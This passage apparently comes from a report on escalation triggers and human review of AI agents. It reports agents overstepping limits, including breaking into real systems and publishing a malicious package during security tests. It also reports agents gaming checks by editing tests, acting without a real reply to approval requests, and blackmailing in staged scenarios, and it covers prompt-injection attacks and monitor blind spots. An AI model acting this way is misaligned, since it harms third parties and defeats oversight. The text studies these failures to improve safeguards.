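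These are correlations. The researchers adjusted for the number of conditions patients had, but patients who prompt many reminders may still be harder to treat. The results suggest that clutter and repetition within a case do more harm than a long working day. For an AI agent, that would mean cutting repeated requests to approve the same kind of file edit before trying to reduce the daily total.

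### 1.2 seconds per denial

Reviewers may also hurry because their employer wants them to. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a program to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When a claim did not match the list, the program sent it to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign off on 50.

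At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not open the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor and appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer who had read van Terheyden's medical record found that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial.

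Someone who checked only that a licensed doctor had signed each denial would see nothing wrong with this process. To enforce a law like California's SB 1120, a regulator would also need records of how long the doctors spent or which files they opened.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that these policies can do harm. After surveying 41 such policies, he concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight required of them. An agency can still use the promise of human review to justify adopting a flawed system, then blame the reviewer when the system goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit this case for public approval before adopting the system.

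The Cigna case supports Green's worry about legitimacy, since a doctor's signature made automated denials look like medical judgments. It is weaker evidence that people can't review automated decisions well, because the independent reviewer who had the medical record corrected the mistake. Green's proposal would still have helped, because a company that had to prove its reviewers caught errors could not have relied on reviews that took 1.2 seconds per case.

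### Fewer and larger decisions

The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval of a whole task instead of each step. In the branch example, the agent could show one list of 30 branches, with each branch's owner and the date of its last change, instead of asking 30 times.

Anthropic's figures on plans suggest that people engage more with larger decisions. But a user may reject a plan only because they wanted a different design, and Anthropic did not test whether users notice dangerous steps in plans. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan.

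One recommendation is to group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together. Grouping unrelated cases just makes it easier to approve or deny them all at once, as Cigna's doctors did with batches of 50.

Another way to reduce requests is to let the agent take reversible actions without asking. If a hosting service kept deleted branches for 30 days, the user could restore any that a colleague still needed, so they wouldn't have to approve each deletion. This doesn't work for payments or emails, and it works for files only if someone notices the loss in time. A sandbox also limits the damage an agent can do without approval, but Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

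Designers can also rank requests by severity so that the most serious ones stand out. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of drug alerts from 2004 at two hospitals. At the hospital whose software graded alerts by severity, doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and doctors may have been unable to override the most severe warnings at the first hospital, which could explain the 100% rate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, found that graded alerts had shown promise only in studies at single sites.

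### Giving the reviewer evidence

A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the information needed to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run.

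*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to have better information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

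The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
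| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the screen quoted the user's restriction, stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and linked to the steps that showed this. Compared with the short description, this version more than halved unsafe approvals but doubled review time. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The further drop from organising it was small and could have been due to chance.

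Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to read carefully. The same screen might help less if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous. It also helps only if the software that assembles the evidence detects the connection between the file and the invoices.

Employers can also protect reviewers' attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice at doing the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. They argue that people who only supervise gradually lose the skills they need for oversight. These proposals draw on research into automation in general, and nobody has yet tested them together on people who approve agents' actions.

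### Staffing a review desk

The number of reviewers an organisation needs is:

referrals per day × minutes per case ÷ minutes each reviewer has per day

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and every flagged action goes to a central team. Each reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases. Four minutes per case is a plausible starting point, since Cigna set that target for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. But Cigna's doctors complained that they could not do a good job in that time, according to a follow-up report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group.

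The following table uses the error rates from the earlier worked example and from Claude Code's classifier.

| Trigger | Referrals a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed | Time per case with only two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 858 | 57 | 10 | 50 seconds |
| Worked example | 509 | 34 | 6 | 85 seconds |
| Both stages | 48 | 3.2 | 1 | 15 minutes |

The second stage lets through one more dangerous action a day than the fast filter alone, but using both may still be safer. Suppose reviewers refuse 5% of dangerous actions when they have 858 cases and 17% when they have 48, in line with the late and early rates in Anthropic's experiment. They would stop about 0.5 of the 10 dangerous actions with the fast filter alone and 1.4 with both stages. If better evidence and more time let them refuse 76%, as in the best version of Hossain and colleagues' screen, they would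 stop 6.3 with both stages. Blocking everything the classifier flagged would stop 8.3, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions that a reviewer could have approved.

A company with a fixed review team can limit referrals to the number the team can handle. Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases, at ten minutes per case, can handle 72 a day, so the company would send them the 72 that most need review.

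The company also needs a rule for referrals the team has no time to examine, from the 73rd case on. If the system approves them automatically, an attacker can hide one harmful action behind a flood of harmless ones. The same attack can work on tired reviewers. In Turan's simulation, when the trigger escalated 88% of routine actions, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after only 50 harmless ones. When the trigger escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100. Holding or refusing unexamined actions is safer than approving them, but an attacker could then use the flood to block legitimate work.

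A fixed limit on the number of reviews does not work where people have a right to review. If 200 refused borrowers a day ask a bank for a human decision and each case takes 15 minutes, the bank needs 50 hours of review a day, or nine reviewers. If it employs only two, who can handle 48 cases a day, it cannot review just the 48 strongest complaints. It has to hire more people or set its software to refuse fewer loans.

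## Missed cases and who decides that a trigger has been met

Even a well-staffed review desk can only examine the cases that reach it, and some never do because nobody listed that kind of case. For example, a developer might require a coding agent to ask before it edits a test file. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes behavior this rule would miss, in which some models left the tests alone but changed what "equal" meant in their own code so that any answer passed.

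Whoever applies the list may also fail to recognise a case that it covers. During a security exercise, an Anthropic model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. A rule against attacking anyone outside the exercise would have covered that company, but the model probably wouldn't have applied the rule, because it mistook the company for part of the exercise.

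A harmful act can also be split into steps that each look minor. Another Anthropic model needed an email account before it could publish malicious software. When researchers replayed the session and asked why it was continuing, it answered that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful act itself.

Finally, the people judging a case may prefer not to escalate it. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, leaving some tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries out of one. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The drop was within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake, which it blames on imperfect information. But Anthropic also wanted a model that customers would like when it decided whether the drop mattered.

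A longer list of triggers helps with cases that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't help when whoever applies it misreads a case or would rather not refer it.

### Security tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model received a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to find on it. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

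Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, because it expected its target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

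If a rule had required the model to ask a person before acting on any real outside system, the model would have had to judge which systems were real. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, and it clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence but seldom did so during the task.

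Stronger evidence might not have stopped the model. Anthropic replayed the point where the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. It gave up the original upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

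Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the similar name, made a different mistake. When asked during replays, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it said it had authorisation 75% of the time. A record showing that the business was years old barely changed its behaviour, but a banner prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from 69% to 23%. In most of the remaining cases, it only read from the system.

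A rule about real systems might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5, and a rule about unauthorised systems would probably have stopped neither. Under a rule about network addresses, ordinary software could have checked each connection against a list of permitted machines and halted the run at the first connection to a machine not on the list, without relying on the model's judgment.

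In the third incident, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, decided that the internet was a complete replica, and broke into a stranger's system. The model stopped after recognising the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it should stop, and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of another misconfiguration, so the request reached nobody. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session, in which it also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

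### What four judges can see and what they stand to lose

An organisation can let the acting model, a second model, its own staff or an outsider decide whether a trigger has been met.

| Judge | What it can see | What escalating could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting model | The task so far, including its own reasoning | Nothing directly, but training may have rewarded finishing the task |
| Second model | Whatever the designers pass to it | Nothing, if its designers do not reward it for letting work through |
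| Organisation's staff | Internal records, the customer's history and colleagues' views | Time, revenue or customers' trust |
| Outsider | What the organisation lets it see | Little from the delay, but possibly future access or income |

The acting model is present for every action, but its earlier work can distort its judgment. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came just before its next action and in 40% if it came three turns earlier. An instruction to escalate given at the start of a task lasting many hours may therefore have little effect by the time it is needed. Models are also poor at estimating their own chance of being right, which makes any trigger that depends on their confidence less reliable.

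If a second model decides whether a trigger has been met, it isn't judging its own earlier decisions. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass on those tests was a cheat. A judge model caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules that checked the record of the agent's actions caught only 27. One rule looked for values copied from the tests, so it missed cheats that didn't copy any. Each method wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes.

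The cheats in Ghosh's study were easy to see because each one added a special case to fit the failing test. Zhong and colleagues found that judge models caught 86% to 89% of cheating on similar short problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger tasks involving several files.

A judge model's performance also depends on whether it reads the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports Claude Code's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier.

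But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not described the harm in its reasoning. An organisation could run a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and escalate if either run flags a problem. That would catch both kinds of case, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

Staff can investigate further than either model and ask each other for advice. They also have the most reasons of any judge not to escalate, including the privacy of the people they would report.

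### A flagged account and a call to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police.

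OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. Its threshold for referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

In February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack.

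By 26 February, OpenAI had changed its policy. The Next Web (2026) reports that a user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence before OpenAI will consider a referral. The company also set up a direct contact with the national police and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess flagged cases. It said it would have referred the user under the new policy. The change is voluntary, and as of April, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats.

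The first trigger worked, and the software flagged the account for people to review. The case did not meet the second trigger, for referral outside the company. The word "imminent" excluded anyone still months from acting, and this attack came about eight months later. The employees who wanted to call the police may have seen a danger that the written threshold was too narrow to cover.

One case that ended in a massacre can't establish that the lower threshold is better. Many people describe violence in fiction or in anger and never act on it, and each unnecessary referral gives the police someone's private conversations. To judge the new threshold, an outsider would need to know how many people OpenAI now refers and how many of them pose a real danger. The police can check facts that a chatbot company can't, such as whether someone owns a gun, but only if the company tells them about the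 person.

### Giving the agent a way to escalate

An agent that recognises a problem also needs somewhere to report it. In 2025, Francesca Gomez tested ten models in a staged scenario where an agent could commit blackmail. A reporting channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. In the usual version of this scenario, the agent is about to be replaced, so a guaranteed pause gives it part of what it could gain through blackmail. Agents might use a channel less if it offered them no such benefit.

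In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) then tried the idea on coding. She gave eight models nine problems with faulty tests, which rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or editing the tests. Some agents received a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, some a written policy against cheating, and some both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

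| What the agent received | Runs with cheating | Runs in which it used the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | Not available |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | Not available |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and the models solved about as many problems as before. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated. One of them cheated more often with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither.

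Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real fault. But every problem had a fault, and even with both the tool and the policy, agents reported one in only about a quarter of runs. Some agents could not have known about the fault, because in at least two problems it was in tests hidden from them. Others noticed something wrong but didn't mention it. Across all runs, including those without the tool, a monitor found concerns about the tests in the agents' reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but the agents mentioned any concerns in their submitted answers in only 12%.

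The instructions also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment measured the effect of both that advice and the tool. Gomez acknowledges this and notes that all nine problems came from one benchmark.

Zhong and colleagues tried a simpler channel, telling models that if they found an error in the task, they should submit a phrase that asked for human intervention and immediately ended the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A company that switches models therefore can't assume the new one will use the channel as often as the old one.

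Timing may matter too. Anthropic replayed its research model's incident, adding a command for ending the task and instructions that the model could use it without penalty if the environment had failed. Just after its target shut down, the model quit within four turns in every replay. Later, while it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

An organisation can also ask the agent about problems instead of waiting for it to volunteer them. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats while working, but disclosed every one when Ghosh asked for a final report on what they had changed and anything the user should know. Asking takes little effort, but a final report comes too late to stop a payment or a deletion.

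These results come from short tasks in which a test plainly contradicted its instructions and reporting the fault harmed nobody. An agent in an ordinary office would face less obvious problems and might have to report its own user. Staged scenarios also reproduce the error in Anthropic's incidents poorly. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

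There is less evidence from real incidents, but it also suggests that agents would use a way out. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face break-in listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of four patterns of misalignment that contributed to it. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised.

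### Catch-all clauses and open referral

A catch-all clause requires an agent to escalate anything that could seriously harm people outside the task, even if no other rule applies. This covers cases nobody foresaw, but an agent that misreads a listed case may also misread the catch-all.

Better wording can reduce this problem. Opus 4.7 usually said that it was authorised to attack the real company. But when Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not cover this. A clause could therefore require the agent to name who gave permission, and to escalate if it can't.

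That would have done less to stop Mythos 5. When researchers got it to admit some possibility of real harm and asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

The clause should apply to the agent's plan as well as its next action, so that it catches harm split into steps. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package, and it published the package more than 1,300 actions later. Someone would have had hours to intervene if the plan had triggered review, but almost no time if only publication had.

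Open referral lets other people escalate a case when the person who usually decides does not. US hospitals already use it for ethics consultations. An AI company could accept referrals from any employee and from outsiders affected by its systems. But OpenAI's employees did raise the Tumbler Ridge case, and the company still decided against referral. Open referral could have changed the outcome only if the employees had been able to reach someone with the power to overrule that decision.

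If agents can make referrals too, someone has to check what they report. Gomez cites research in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

### Checking the cases nobody escalated

Random review can reveal misses that no one reported. If a share *m* of the unescalated cases needed review, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

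If 1% of the cases were misses, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. Rarer misses are much harder to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the trigger left about 9,491 unescalated, and one of those was dangerous. Checking 300 of them at random would find the dangerous one only about 3% of the time.

A targeted search works better than random sampling for very rare events. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Those incidents involved only seven runs, so a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had about a one in 7,000 chance of including any of them.

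A targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of others that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. It is therefore worth also having a small random sample read, preferably by someone who did not make the original decisions. For instance, OpenAI could have an outside panel review a sample of accounts that it banned for violent content but did not report to the police.

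### Outsiders with standing access

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) says that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

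OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements, announced in November, for more limited work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

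| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff | Within a scope agreed for each group |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company may hold back | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information; OpenAI may also request a delay |
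| Right to discuss the limits | METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

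By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. The right to discuss such limits is valuable because readers might otherwise take an inconclusive report as reassurance.

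Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The objection about authority is correct, since METR cannot stop a release or force a referral. But METR can still help uncover missed cases. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR, which suggests that preparing for an outsider can make a company examine its own records more closely.

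How much the public learns depends on what the company redacts. METR examined internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions probably do more damage when the evidence of risk is also commercially valuable, as in METR's later study of AI acceleration at Anthropic.

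Gyges's point about staffing is harder to answer, because six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts. They have to rely on searches and samples, and if the company defines the scope of those, it can leave out the same cases that its triggers missed.

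## How to test whether triggers are obeyed

METR's six researchers can read only a small part of Anthropic's records, and how much they can conclude from a clean sample depends on what they are testing.

A tester has to check whether the trigger fired when its condition held, whether a real review followed, and whether the condition was the right one. For example, a rule might require an agent to show the user a list of any shared branches it did not create before deleting them. The agent might delete the branches without stopping, or it might stop and the user might approve the list without reading it. Even if both follow the rule, the agent might do damage that the rule doesn't cover, such as overwriting a branch's history.

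Counting escalations does not answer any of these questions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But the total includes both correct blocks and false alarms. In the earlier worked example, the trigger escalated about 509 actions, nine of them dangerous. A useless trigger that escalated 509 harmless actions would produce the same count. A falling count is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the trigger may have broken.

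### Four ways to test a trigger

The most direct method is to plant seeded test cases, for which the testers already know the right answer:

1. The testers write some cases that the rule covers and some similar ones that it doesn't.
2. They mix these into ordinary work, so that the agent and the reviewer can't easily pick them out.
3. They record whether each case reached a reviewer, and what the reviewer decided.
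4. They calculate the miss rate from the cases that the rule covers and the false-alarm rate from the others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a good way to write such cases. To test Auto-review, the reviewer agent in Codex, OpenAI took real sessions from its employees' agents and had a model edit them so that one action became forbidden, for example by deleting the part of a message in which the user had allowed it. OpenAI made 30 cases for each of six categories, including financial commitments and destructive actions. The rest of each session stayed realistic, so the reviewer agent couldn't do well just by spotting an odd scenario.

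A second method is to replay logged decisions against the written rule. The tester turns the rule into a program, runs it over the log and compares its results with which decisions were sent to review. Each disagreement is a possible miss or false alarm. The program can check every logged action, but only if the log contains the facts the rule depends on. For example, if the rule depends on who created a branch and the log doesn't record that, the program can't tell whether the rule applied. The tester also assumes the rule is correct, so replay can't show that its condition was badly chosen.

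Reviewing a random sample of cases that nobody escalated can show whether triggers are obeyed. A person reads each case and judges whether it needed review, regardless of the rule. A harmful case that the rule covers means the trigger failed, while a harmful case that the rule doesn't cover suggests a gap in the rule.

| Method | Missed cases | False alarms | Careless reviews | Wrong condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
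| Seeded cases | Yes | Yes, if some are harmless | Yes, if testers follow them to the reviewer | Not if testers write them from the rule |
| Replay against the written rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random review of unescalated cases | Yes | No | No | Yes, for harms the rule omits |
| Counting escalations | No | No | No | No |

In an outside audit, someone independent carries out any of the first three methods, so the organisation can't choose easy cases or a convenient sample. What the auditor can find depends on the methods they use and what the organisation lets them see.

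### What a clean result proves

The formula for random samples also applies to seeded cases. A trigger that misses 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of catching 300 independent cases in a row, so a tester who finds no misses in 300 can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. More generally, if a test of *n* cases finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

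| Seeded cases | Misses found | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

With 30 cases in each category, Auto-review could get every one right and still miss nearly one in ten similar cases.

Even when a test finds misses, its estimate of the miss rate can still be rough. For the Claude Code classifier, 52 incidents gave a range of 9% to 30%. Narrowing that to two percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 1,350 incidents.

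These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Anthropic commissioned a test that used hidden instructions to try to hijack agents running in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. By the approximation above, the success rate should be below 0.4%. But the testers used 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. If each scenario either always works or never does, there are only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 4%.

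Random review needs much larger samples, because misses are usually rare among the cases nobody escalated.

| Share of unescalated cases that needed review | Cases to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Reviewing 2,995 cases at four minutes each takes about 200 hours. If the reviewer recognises only half of the misses, the number of cases to review doubles to about 6,000. In the worked example, the trigger left 9,491 actions unescalated, and only one of them was dangerous. A reviewer would have to read about 9,000 of these actions to have a 95% chance of finding the dangerous one.

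A company can reduce the work by sampling most heavily where it expects misses. Suppose there are 100 misses among 100,000 unescalated cases, and 80 of them are among the 5,000 cases that came closest to triggering escalation. Reading 186 of those 5,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding a miss. The company would still need to sample the other 95,000 cases separately, because they contain the 20 misses it had least reason to expect.

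### How often OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation

OpenAI published a seeded test of this kind in January 2025 for Operator, its early browser agent. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have. The test measures only missed confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

In a separate trial, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 harmful mistakes, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

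In July 2026, OpenAI published scores for newer models on three kinds of confirmation.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The general score hardly changed across these models. OpenAI did not give the number of cases, so the difference between 98% and 100% could be a single case.

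OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by measuring both what the agent did and whether it asked for approval. Testers gave models tasks in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though every task had a safe solution. They ran the tasks with and without the written policy that tells the agent when to seek approval.

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
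|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent outside | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Sol scored 98% for confirming financial transactions in July, but in this test it made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time with the policy in place. The two tests used different tasks, and OpenAI designed the ones in this test to be difficult. An agent can reliably apply a rule to cases it plainly covers and still fail when the instructions are unclear.

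Running the test without the policy shows how much the policy contributes. The policy more than halved Sol's harmful outcomes but made little difference to Astra's, probably because Astra's training had already made it more careful. A company that tested Astra only with the policy might have credited the policy with nearly all of Astra's good behaviour.

OpenAI also tested "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, on tasks whose scope or permissions changed partway through. The dots passed 45 of 49 tasks, including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed. A true failure rate as high as 16% could still produce 17 passes in a row. In another test, the dots had to keep track of different limits across a series of tasks. Increasing the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten raised the share of runs with moderate overreach from 8.6% to 19.7%, an effect that a test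 with a single short task would miss.

Before deploying a model, a company can also test how the model trades off errors against reviews, using escalation curves like those DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted.

### Attacks that Anthropic never saw

A developer that fixes every failure a tester reports will do better on those cases, but not necessarily on new ones. To check whether improvements carried over to new cases, Apollo Research kept some of its synthetic attacks secret during a two-week test of Claude Code's auto mode. It shared others with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier.

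Apollo then retested the classifier on the secret set. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and secret sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic did not publish separate miss rates for the secret set. If that set also started at 12%, the new rate would be half of 12% plus 2% of the other 88%, or just under 8%. Most of the improvement would then have carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic did not report how the false-alarm rate changed, so the classifier may have improved partly by blocking more of everything. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

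### Whether a real review followed

An agent can ask for permission and then act without a person's answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. A log of the requests alone would have made its behaviour look much better than it was.

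An agent also has to accept a refusal. To test this, OpenAI started a set of sessions just after Auto-review had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of sessions, usually with a similar action, while Astra did so in none.

Testers can check human reviewers by planting dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. A company could do the same at its own review desk, as long as approving a planted request has no effect. But at two planted requests a day, collecting 300 results would take 150 working days. In the meantime, records of review times and opened files would reveal reviews as hasty as Cigna's, though a reviewer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may not have read it.

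### New York's hiring law

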